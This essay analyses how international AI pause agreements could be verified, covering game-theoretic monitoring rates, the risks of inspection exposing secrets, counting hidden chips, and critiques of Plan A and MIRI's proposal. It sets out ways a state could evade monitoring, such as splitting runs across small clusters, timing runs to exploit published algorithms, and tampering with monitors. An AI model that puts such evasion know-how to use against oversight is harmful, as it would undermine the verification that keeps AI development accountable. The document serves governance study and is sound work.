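Short gaps between inspections guarantee timely detection only if each inspection is certain to find the run. Suppose the window is ten months, inspectors come every three months, and each visit has a 25 per cent chance of finding the run. At least three visits fall within the window, so if their chances are independent, the probability of detection in time is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. Inspectors would need about eight visits to reach 90 per cent. Improving the inspection method could help more than inspecting more often.

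### How AI researchers adopted the standard

Baker applies the demand for fast detection in nuclear treaties to AI. He argues that harmful cheating becomes much more likely unless states can detect it quickly and reliably. A state that expects to escape detection has less to fear from cheating, and other states are less likely to stop it if it does cheat. It may also cheat because it suspects the others of cheating.

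Suspicion alone can cause cheating, even when neither side wants to cheat. In an assurance game, each party prefers to comply if the other complies and to cheat if the other cheats. Suppose A's payoff is 3 if both comply, 2 if A cheats, whatever B does, and 0 if A complies while B cheats. A complies only if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that B is complying. Slow detection leaves A unsure about B for longer, and A may start its own secret run as a precaution. Faster detection helps by reassuring A, even if B never intended to cheat.

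Baker also borrowed from nuclear arms control because of its record. For each of three kinds of treaty, he found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system, though these systems had faced few known attempts at serious violations. His optimism about AI depends on preparations, mainly developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up a modest early system that governments can strengthen later.

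Wasil and colleagues want detection before the cheater gains any meaningful advantage, which could be well before breakout. A secret run might produce a useful but limited system after four months and reach breakout after twelve. If the response takes two months, detection at month 9 would still leave time to prevent breakout, but it would be five months too late to meet their standard. That standard is safer for the country that complies, but deterrence may not require it. If the cheater mainly wants breakout, a reliable threat to stop the run at month 11 could deter it from starting.

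Neither Baker nor Wasil and colleagues specify how many days or months "quickly" or "early" means. The IAEA could set a number because it had a significant quantity and a conversion time to work from, and anyone writing an AI treaty would have to find substitutes for both.

### Whether AI has a conversion time

Uranium and plutonium are unusually convenient for nuclear inspectors to track. They are fairly rare and emit radiation, and Baker notes that obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. A bomb also needs a certain amount of them, which better software can't reduce much. Because the IAEA's figures rest on the laws of physics, they are more stable than a limit on training compute can be expected to be.

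There is no agreed number of FLOP at which an AI system gives a country a lasting advantage. The number would depend on what the system can do, how the country uses it and how advanced its rivals are, so a training run that would have been decisive in one year could be ordinary two years later. Gan measures breakout relative to the level at which the leading country stopped, rather than against a fixed quantity.

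Another advantage of nuclear accounting is that it can detect a violation months later. If someone removes plutonium in March, inspectors can still find it missing in December, and Diamond's game relies on such a check at the end of the year. A developer could train a forbidden system on declared chips in March and still have every chip in place in December, so counting the chips would not reveal the run. Wasil and colleagues think that data-centre inspections would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorised runs. Logs on chips at an undeclared site would not help until somebody found the site, so the thorough final check in Diamond's game might never happen.

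The deadline would also shorten over time. Suppose negotiators decide that a run of 10^26 FLOP is the equivalent of a significant quantity, and that a party could hide a cluster performing 10^19 operations a second. The run would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If a response takes 20 days, inspectors have 96 days to detect the run, and perfect inspections every three months are just frequent enough. A year later, better algorithms might have halved the number of operations needed for the same abilities, and the hidden cluster might be twice as fast. The run would then take 29 days, leaving 9 days to detect it, and inspectors would have to come about once a week to meet the same standard. These numbers are invented, but the deadline is likely to keep shortening as long as chips and algorithms improve.

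Defenders of the timely-warning standard can reply that a treaty doesn't need a permanent number. Baker suggests updating compute thresholds so that they still cover high-risk development as algorithms become more efficient. Negotiators could write the method of calculation into the treaty instead of the result. Every six months, say, a technical body would estimate the size of the smallest dangerous run and the speed of the fastest cluster a party could plausibly hide. Dividing the size by the speed gives the time the run would take. The body would subtract the response delay and set the interval between inspections below what was left.

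The nuclear standard is also less fixed than the comparison suggests. A significant quantity only approximates the amount of material a bomb needs. It includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns readers not to confuse its figures with critical masses. Conversion times depend on assumptions about what a country has prepared in advance, and the IAEA has changed how it defines and applies detection times. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Governments agreed on a workable convention without first settling every technical question, and they could probably do the same for AI.

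This reply seems right about the drafting, but it makes the treaty depend on estimates that the parties will dispute. Inspectors don't know the size of a rival's hidden cluster, and companies keep many of their algorithmic advances secret. A government planning to cheat would have good reason to argue for a long window and to delay each revision. A nervous government would argue for a short one, which would mean more intrusive inspections for everyone.

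Revision also cannot help once the run takes less time than the response. In the example, the run takes 29 days after a year of progress. If the response took 30 days instead of 20, even detecting the run on the day it began would be too late.

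## The view that uncertain detection is enough if it comes in time

Monitoring can deter secret training runs without finding every one within the response window, as long as the chance of timely detection is high enough that a run isn't worth the risk. Gan models a pause between two countries as a game, and calculates how high that chance has to be and whether the countries would pay for the monitoring. In the main example, a chance of about one in three is enough.

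### The rules of Gan's game

The two players are government A, which leads in AI, and government B, which is behind. They make one round of decisions, at a public review date during the pause. The four payoffs given earlier are C for cooperation (2.5), T for a breakout that the other country doesn't answer in time (3.2), R for a contested race (1.0) and S for waiting while the other breaks out (0.6).

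The game has four steps.

1. A proposes a monitoring rate m, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, both countries race and each gets R.
2. If B accepts, each country pays ηm in advance, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring.
3. Each country then decides whether to pause or to start a secret run, without knowing what the other has chosen. A country that starts a run cannot call it off. If both start one, each gets R.
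4. If only one country cheats, findings arrive at the rate m. If one arrives within the window w, the other country can restart its own programme, which leaves both with R. Otherwise the cheater gets T and the other country gets S.

In the example, with no response delay, w is 12 months at the start of the pause and shrinks later. The country that kept to the pause prefers to restart after a timely finding because R is larger than S.

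### How likely a finding must be

Suppose A complies. B escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw), so a secret run is worth

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R − ηm.

Complying is worth C − ηm. B has already paid for the monitoring, so the cost is the same either way and drops out of the comparison. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms gives the lowest monitoring rate that deters:

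m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so m must be at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings a month. At that minimum rate, B has a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, and the mean detection delay is about 31 months.

The 32 per cent also follows from treating the run as a bet. Compared with complying, B gains 0.7 if the run succeeds and loses 1.5 if A catches it in time. B breaks even when the chance of being caught in time is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 per cent.

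A system with a mean detection delay of 31 months can still help deter B from a 12-month run, because a third of its findings would come in the first year. The mean also includes findings that would come only after five or ten years, which don't affect B's decision. A system that found half of all secret runs in month 6 and never found the rest would deter B more strongly, even though it would have no finite mean delay, while one that always took exactly 31 months would not deter B at all. Deterrence depends on the chance of a finding before the window closes, and a treaty that specified an average delay could fail to account for that.

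In the repeated game with breakout, set out earlier, deterrence needed an 80 per cent chance of detection before breakout, because a breakout gave the cheater 4 a year more than complying and being caught gave it only 1 a year less. Uncertain detection is enough in Gan's example because B has a lot to lose by cheating, and success would add little to what it already gets from the pause, partly because a breakout raises the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent.

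### What the countries would pay for monitoring

A country joins the agreement only if cooperation, after paying for monitoring, is at least as good as the race it would otherwise face. This requires C − ηm ≥ R, or

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

With η = 27, neither country would pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Deterrence requires only 0.0319, so an agreement is possible, and both countries prefer the lowest rate that deters. At that rate, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither would pay for more than 0.028 findings a month. Deterrence would then be impossible from the first day, even though both countries would prefer a pause to a race.

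The two conditions can hold together only if the window is long enough:

w ≥ ξη/(C − R).

In the example, this minimum is 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the countries could deter cheating only by spending more than the pause is worth to them.

The η of 27 is a chosen value, like the payoffs. Other values in the same formulas give quite different answers.

| Change to the example | Chance of a timely finding needed | Monitoring rate needed | Most that both would pay for |
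|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 43% | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Both governments value control at 8 instead of 4 | 50% | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Neither government expects any catastrophe | 70% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

In the second row, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, so deterring it takes more monitoring, but it will pay for less. Doubling the value of control makes both cheating more tempting and the pause more valuable, so an agreement remains possible. No agreement is possible in the last row, where governments see no danger in AI. Pausing then saves them only development costs, and a breakout carries no extra risk. Most of Gan's case for tolerating slow detection therefore depends on both governments fearing a catastrophe.

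### Stopping a run and reassuring the other side

At the rate that just deters, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If A will tolerate at most a chance β that such a run succeeds, it needs e^(−mw) to be no larger than β. Gan writes this stricter rule as

m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

For β = 10 per cent and a 12-month window, m must be at least 2.303/12 = 0.192 a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. The next table gives the cost to each country at η = 27, in the same units as the payoffs.

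| Chance that a secret run succeeds | Monitoring rate | Mean detection delay | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 31 months | 0.9 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 18 months | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 9 months | 3.1 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5 months | 5.2 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 4 months | 6.7 |

The second row is the most the countries would pay for, and it still lets about half of all secret runs succeed. η would have to fall from 27 to below 8 to cut that share to 10 per cent at a price both would accept.

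Weak monitoring also does little to reassure a suspicious government. If A starts with the same 20 per cent suspicion as in the earlier example, a year without a finding at the minimum deterrent rate should lower that suspicion only to about 15 per cent. At 0.192 findings a month, a year without a finding could lower it to between 2 and 3 per cent. A may still feel safe at the minimum rate, but only because it trusts that B understands the odds and values a breakout as A thinks it does.

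B's choice also depends on how likely it thinks A is to be cheating. At the minimum rate, B gets 2.5 from either choice if A is complying. If A is cheating, B gets 1.0 by cheating too and only about 0.73 by complying, so any doubt about A makes cheating the better choice. At 0.04 findings a month, B does better by complying as long as it puts the chance that A is cheating below 36 per cent. A little more monitoring than deterrence strictly requires therefore makes the agreement much more robust, and the countries in this example could manage it.

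If each country is sure that the other will cheat, cheating is the best choice for both at any monitoring rate. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium of the game, and Gan's result shows only that a pause is possible.

### What the game leaves out

The minimum rate has no margin for underestimating how much the other side values a breakout. If B secretly values a breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it takes 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either country would accept. A may never learn the true figure, since B has good reason to play down its interest in a breakout.

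The game also assumes that every finding is true and public. If a country that complies instead has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a false alarm that restarts the race, complying is worth 2.35 rather than 2.5, and the chance of a timely response needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 39 per cent. The game leaves out disputes over whether a finding is true. If a finding rests on a spy's report that A can't reveal, for example, B may deny it and other governments may not believe it.

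Gan assumes governments are risk neutral, so they care only about average payoffs. A cautious government would probably turn down a gamble worth the same on average as complying, so deterring it would take less monitoring. A leader who expects to lose power unless the country pulls ahead might accept much worse odds than a risk-neutral government would.

The model covers only one round of decisions, so it leaves out how the prospect of future rounds affects present choices. Gan expects that renewing the pause repeatedly could make an agreement easier, but that false findings and monitoring results seen by only one side could make it harder.

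### When monitoring exposes secrets

In the game, the only cost of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this cost is typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and war. They think the bigger problem is what the inspectors learn. Inspectors who visit a military base to check that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

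In their model, a state that could arm chooses whether to open itself to monitoring by another state. If it stays closed, the other state must rely on its own spies and satellites. If it opens up, the other state is more likely to detect cheating, but may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

An agreement has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* sets the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating. The *security requirement* sets the highest level at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible, because the monitored state has no reason to believe a promise not to misuse the information.

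If monitoring revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, cheating would give a state no more of a head start than it could get without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of arming. But monitoring would never have to be perfect. Their online appendix shows that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

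A simple extension of Gan's game shows how the security requirement would affect an AI pause. Suppose A could get R by abandoning the pause, plus v for each unit of monitoring because of what it has learned. A keeps to the pause only if R + vm ≤ C, or

m ≤ (C − R)/v.

This is a second upper limit on monitoring, and it applies even if monitoring is free. If v were 60, B could safely accept only 0.025 findings a month, less than the 0.0319 needed to deter it. Stricter standards are harder to meet safely. In this example, deterrence is possible if v is below 47, but limiting successful runs to 10 per cent would require v to be below 8. Governments that can accept uncertain detection therefore have a better chance of reaching an agreement that protects their secrets.

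Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit would also have revealed how his guards protected him. US officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

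Other cases turned out better. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles did need inspections. The US first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them itself because of what Soviet inspectors would see. The negotiators settled on less access and a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

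These cases are good evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show how often it is decisive. Governments have other reasons to refuse inspectors, and a state that does plan to cheat can always claim to be protecting its secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the US wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the US had suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union three. By February 1963, the US had lowered its number to seven, while the Soviet Union said it might agree to two or three.

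Both sides knew that inspectors might see too much. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution to stop inspectors from spying on their way to a site. He also acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur at a highly sensitive defence installation.

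Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Invented figures show how both could have been reasonable. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, and ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test site, three visits would have a 37 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 68 per cent chance. With payoffs like those in Gan's example, three visits would be enough to deter the tests, but a government that wanted to be fairly sure of exposing one would ask for at least seven.

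The two sides never agreed on inspections. In July, Khrushchev said he would not permit any, not even the two or three he had previously accepted. In August, the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. *Towards a Test Ban*, published in The Harvard Crimson in March, reported that the US held it could detect atmospheric and ocean tests from outside Soviet territory. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the treaty covered the tests that each side could detect without inspectors.

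But the fear of spying may not fully explain the failure. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought it useless to haggle over the number of visits when the Soviets had repeatedly said they would accept none. There was also a misunderstanding, with Khrushchev believing that a US negotiator had offered to settle for two to four visits and the negotiator insisting he had said eight to ten. The Harvard Crimson suggested that advances in seismology had made the US demand look unwarranted.

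### What monitoring AI would reveal

The War on the Rocks essay describes the same problem in a hypothetical agreement that would require the US and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. To check that a run stayed within the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models.

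How much inspectors learn by accident depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how the mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley takes from it a comparison between missiles in silos, which are fairly easy to recognise from a distance, and biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI compute falls in between. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips can serve customers, researchers and the military.

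Better sensors may not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that improves monitoring does not always make agreements easier, because it can also improve espionage. Reports that look harmless can reveal a lot when combined. Daley warns that regular summaries of chip use could show how often a company runs experiments, and that analysts could combine them with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from data it hands over today.

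Supporters of verification hope to check compliance without exposing secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to run privacy-preserving computations. Ideally, each government would learn only whether the other's training runs had followed the rules, much as the sensor at the missile factory showed only whether a missile was banned.

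If this worked, v in the extended game would be close to zero, and the security requirement would hardly restrict monitoring. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. They still concluded that governments could probably verify rules on data-centre computations after about five years of serious effort, though they judged that such rules are not verifiable today.

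Nobody has yet shown that the proposal can keep secrets from a rival government with a large intelligence service, which is its most important test. Daley calls its ability to do so conjecture. Each side would have to be convinced that the hardware reports accurately and that nobody has hidden a way to extract more information from it. The sides would also have to agree on what the hardware may record, how long anyone may keep the records, and who may see them.

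Hidden compute is a harder problem, because inspectors looking for it might have to search military bases and other places that hold unrelated secrets. If B refused to let them in, A could not tell whether B was hiding a training run or protecting something else.

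## The view that limiting hidden computing power matters more than fast detection

An agreement that keeps hidden compute small gives inspectors more time, because a cheater with few chips takes longer to finish a secret run. If the run needs a year to reach breakout, inspectors have only months to find it, but if it needs ten years, they have most of a decade. On this view, governments should put most of their effort into counting chips, and can then accept slow detection.

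### How long a run takes

The time a training run needs is

duration = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation).

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips reach only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations (FLOP) then takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days. The table gives the duration for other numbers of hidden chips and other sizes of run.

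| Hidden H100s | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The formula also gives the largest hidden stock of chips an agreement can tolerate. If a run of 10^26 FLOP has to take at least five years, the cheater must have fewer than about 1,600 chips. If only a run of 10^28 FLOP would be dangerous, the limit is about 160,000. How well this approach works therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs, which nobody knows.

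In Gan's game, longer training runs are much easier to deter. If a secret run takes ten years instead of 12 months, a tenth of the monitoring rate is enough to deter it, and the mean detection delay can be 26 years instead of 31 months. Slowing the cheater could also let the countries in the example meet a stricter aim, that no more than 10 per cent of secret runs succeed. This would cost each country about 0.5 in Gan's units instead of 5.2, and they would pay up to 1.5.

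Better algorithms shorten every duration in the table. If the number of operations needed fell by two-thirds each year, the 289-day run would take 32 days after two years, and the 29-day run would take 3 days. *How to Catch a GPU* gives no figure for how fast algorithms improve. The number of hidden chips that can be tolerated falls in proportion to the operations needed, so cutting those operations to a third lowers the limit from 1,600 chips to about 530.

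### Counting the chips

Publicly available records already account for most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* draws on work by Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace much of the remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. The paper uses that figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

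A million chips is about 5 per cent of the total. If each performed like an H100, together they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three days, so the present count is far too imprecise for slow detection to be safe. But this is a worst case, because the missing chips probably belong to many owners, and governments that had signed an agreement could demand sales records that Epoch could not see.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, collected reports of chips being smuggled past American export controls, including one order for servers with 2,400 H100s. A Chinese start-up founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. That is one person's guess, but 100,000 hidden H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a month.

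New chips are easier to control than existing ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a cheater cannot add to its hidden stock after the agreement begins, so inspectors need to search only for chips made earlier.

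The hidden stock of chips might even shrink. Some participants in the debate about Plan A think chips last only about five years in use. If so, a project that could not replace its chips would lose most of them before finishing a ten-year run.

### Plan A's estimate of what China could hide

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A, relies heavily on limiting hidden computing power. Under the plan, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Even then, the essay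 reports, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The scenario's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the comments on the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the US also carries out its side of the plan competently. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of this range. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that the US finds the project later.

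One branch of the scenario follows a smaller project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the project has about a two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else devotes to that work. One reader took the branch to mean that the project would not reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until about 2044, and asked why it would take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one. The group answered that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it.

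Under the run-duration formula, a stock of 500,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in six days. In ten years it could perform about 6 × 10^28 operations, 600 times as many. A decade is therefore a plausible estimate only if developing superintelligence, including the many experiments along the way, takes far more computing than today's training runs. The group may be right about that, but limiting the hidden stock to this size would not stop a cheater who wanted a system only somewhat better than today's.

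The group does not give a firm date by which the US would find the project. It expects that by 2040 better technology, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI without exposing secrets, would make both countries very confident that no covert project existed. It thinks the US would very probably detect a project of this size even without such technology, but is less sure. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

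A project that starts later, when AI can already do much of the work of AI research, has less left to discover, so the same hidden chips leave the other side less time. For this reason, the group thinks Plan A would work better if it started earlier.

### MIRI's lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, proposed a stricter agreement in 2025 to prevent superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Three other proposals in the survey set their bans at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

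A cluster of 16 H100s would need almost five years to perform 10^24 FLOP and about 500 years to perform 10^26, so someone who stayed just under the chip limit could do little harm with one cluster. But a low limit on training compute is easier to break. About 160 hidden H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in six months, and inspectors would struggle to find so few.

A country could break the limit without reaching breakout, though. Leading systems of 2024 took more than ten times as much computing as MIRI's ban allows, so a run slightly above the limit would probably give a country no lasting advantage with today's methods. The low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the operations needed for a dangerous system fell from 10^26 to 10^25, a ban at 10^24 would still cover it, while a ban at 10^27 would have been too loose even before the drop.

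MIRI also wants to slow algorithmic progress. Its proposed agreement would prohibit dangerous kinds of AI research and might place auditors inside organisations that could do it. Supporters expect some chips and some research to escape control, but not enough to sustain a serious attempt at superintelligence. If the parties found cheating, they could respond with anything from sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure.

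MIRI acknowledges that under these rules countries would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its technological lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. It accepts these drawbacks because it considers a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

### When the hidden project can read the research

A hidden project can use published discoveries without having the chips that produced them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, critics of Plan A fear that researchers will publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would make research public so that no company could conceal a dangerous breakthrough, but a covert project could then read about it too.

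In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job. Companies around the world quickly notice. The two presidents argue and eventually agree to ban the technique, but by then the results are public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, quotes the scenario's statement that the advance would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. The critique objects that Plan A has no settled procedure for such decisions beyond threats and bargaining. The lack of one would presumably also make bans slow.

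A simple model shows how much published progress could help. Let D be the number of years a run would take with today's algorithms, and suppose the operations it needs fall at a steady rate a. A cheater who waits s years before starting finishes after

s + D × e^(−as) years.

If D is longer than 1/a, the cheater finishes soonest by waiting until the run would take exactly 1/a years. The total time is then

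(1 + ln(aD))/a.

Suppose the number of operations needed for a training run halves every year, so that a = 0.69. A project with 1,000 hidden H100s would need 7.9 years for a 10^26 FLOP run if it started now. If it waits 2.5 years, it can finish the run in 1.4 years, or 3.9 years from now. With only 100 chips, the run would take 79 years at today's efficiency, but the project could finish about 7.2 years from now by waiting longer before it starts.

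Cutting the hidden stock to a tenth therefore delays the end of the cheater's run by only 3.3 years in this model, compared with 71 years if algorithms did not improve. The run lasts 1.4 years with either stock. Until it starts, inspectors can find only idle chips, so a longer delay doesn't necessarily give them a longer run to detect.

The model probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that a small cluster benefits from every advance. One participant in the same discussion estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so it mainly helps developers with a lot of compute. If that is right, a small hidden project would fall further behind. But the estimate is informal, and a new kind of algorithm could be an exception. Another reader pointed out that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second by one common estimate, roughly the speed of one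 H100. Nothing known about computing rules out a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

Plan A replies that its proposal also slows algorithmic progress, and that it makes lawful AI more capable mainly by adding compute, because algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not. If lawful compute grows a hundredfold while the hidden stock stays fixed, the covert project's share falls by the same factor.

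Stopping publication would deal with the problem more directly. But if American and Chinese officials still shared discoveries, as one critic proposed, both governments would know how to build a very efficient system and could run it in secret. Restricting publication would keep the knowledge from companies and smaller countries, but either government could still be tempted to cheat. The scenario also raises the concern that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI had become.

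### Spreading a run over many sites

Better methods for training across slow connections could let a cheater split a run among small sites. A stock of 10,000 H100s would make 625 clusters of 16, each just below MIRI's monitoring threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that such methods will make any compute limit harder to enforce. It adds that training might also move to consumer chips, which its analysis does not cover.

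A training run divided among sites would probably be slower. If waiting for data between sites reduced utilisation from 40 to 10 per cent, 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years instead of 289 days. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and electricity bills that could expose the run. If each of 625 sites had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one would be exposed that year is 99.8 per cent, by the same formula that Stigler used for secret price cuts.

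That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because small sites attract less attention and the chance of finding each could be far below 1 per cent. If one careful organisation runs them all, investigators might find either all of the sites or none. Finding one cluster would also remove only 16 chips, though it could lead investigators to the rest. Counting chips from the factory onwards is a better defence than searching for buildings, because spreading the chips across 625 sites does not change how many are missing. Counting would not help with consumer chips unless the agreement covered those too.

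### Lawful chips and "dry tinder"

A limit on hidden chips doesn't restrict declared chips, which a country could use for forbidden training on the day an agreement broke down. If it redirected a million declared H100s, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days.

Plan A would make this danger much greater, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. From about 2030, the plan would hold back software progress while compute kept growing, by about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The essay compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

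The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, and the better systems then improve it even faster. Forethought uses the scenario's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes this process about five times as fast. Two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it 25 (5²) times as fast, shortening a year-long explosion to about two weeks. Four by 2040 would make it 625 (5⁴) times as fast, shortening the same explosion to less than a day. A cheater could also start using every software technique that the agreement had made public but banned.

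Those speeds would undo the benefit of a small hidden stock. With Gan's payoffs and an immediate response, the longest mean detection delay that still deters would fall to about 38 days for a two-week explosion and about a day and a half for the fastest. The payoffs would surely be different by then, and any delay in responding would mean detection had to be faster still. If the response took two days, no detection system could prevent a one-day explosion.

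Plan A would put each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them. As Forethought describes it, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted messages. Forethought doubts that the victim could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within hours, because the cheater could tamper with the monitoring, copy its new system elsewhere and prepare to defend the sites. It doubts even more that a government would choose to destroy so much of the world economy. A reader replied to Forethought that good enough verification of compute would solve most of these problems.

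How much the extra danger matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one, building more data centres could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to avert.

Governments could instead stop building chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario thought that heavily restricting the supply of compute could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. MIRI's agreement would cap chip production and switch off chips that inspectors could not verify. With fewer lawful chips, a covert project that built a better system would also have less hardware to copy it onto.

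But software is what leaks most easily to hidden projects. To limit this, Forethought suggests better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on the chips a covert project would have. The reader who trusted verification considered software harder to predict and govern than compute, because one discovery could suddenly reduce how much computing a dangerous system needs. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting hardware first. Countries could then add data centres later if software proved too hard to control, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

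## How long a cheater needs, and why that time shrinks

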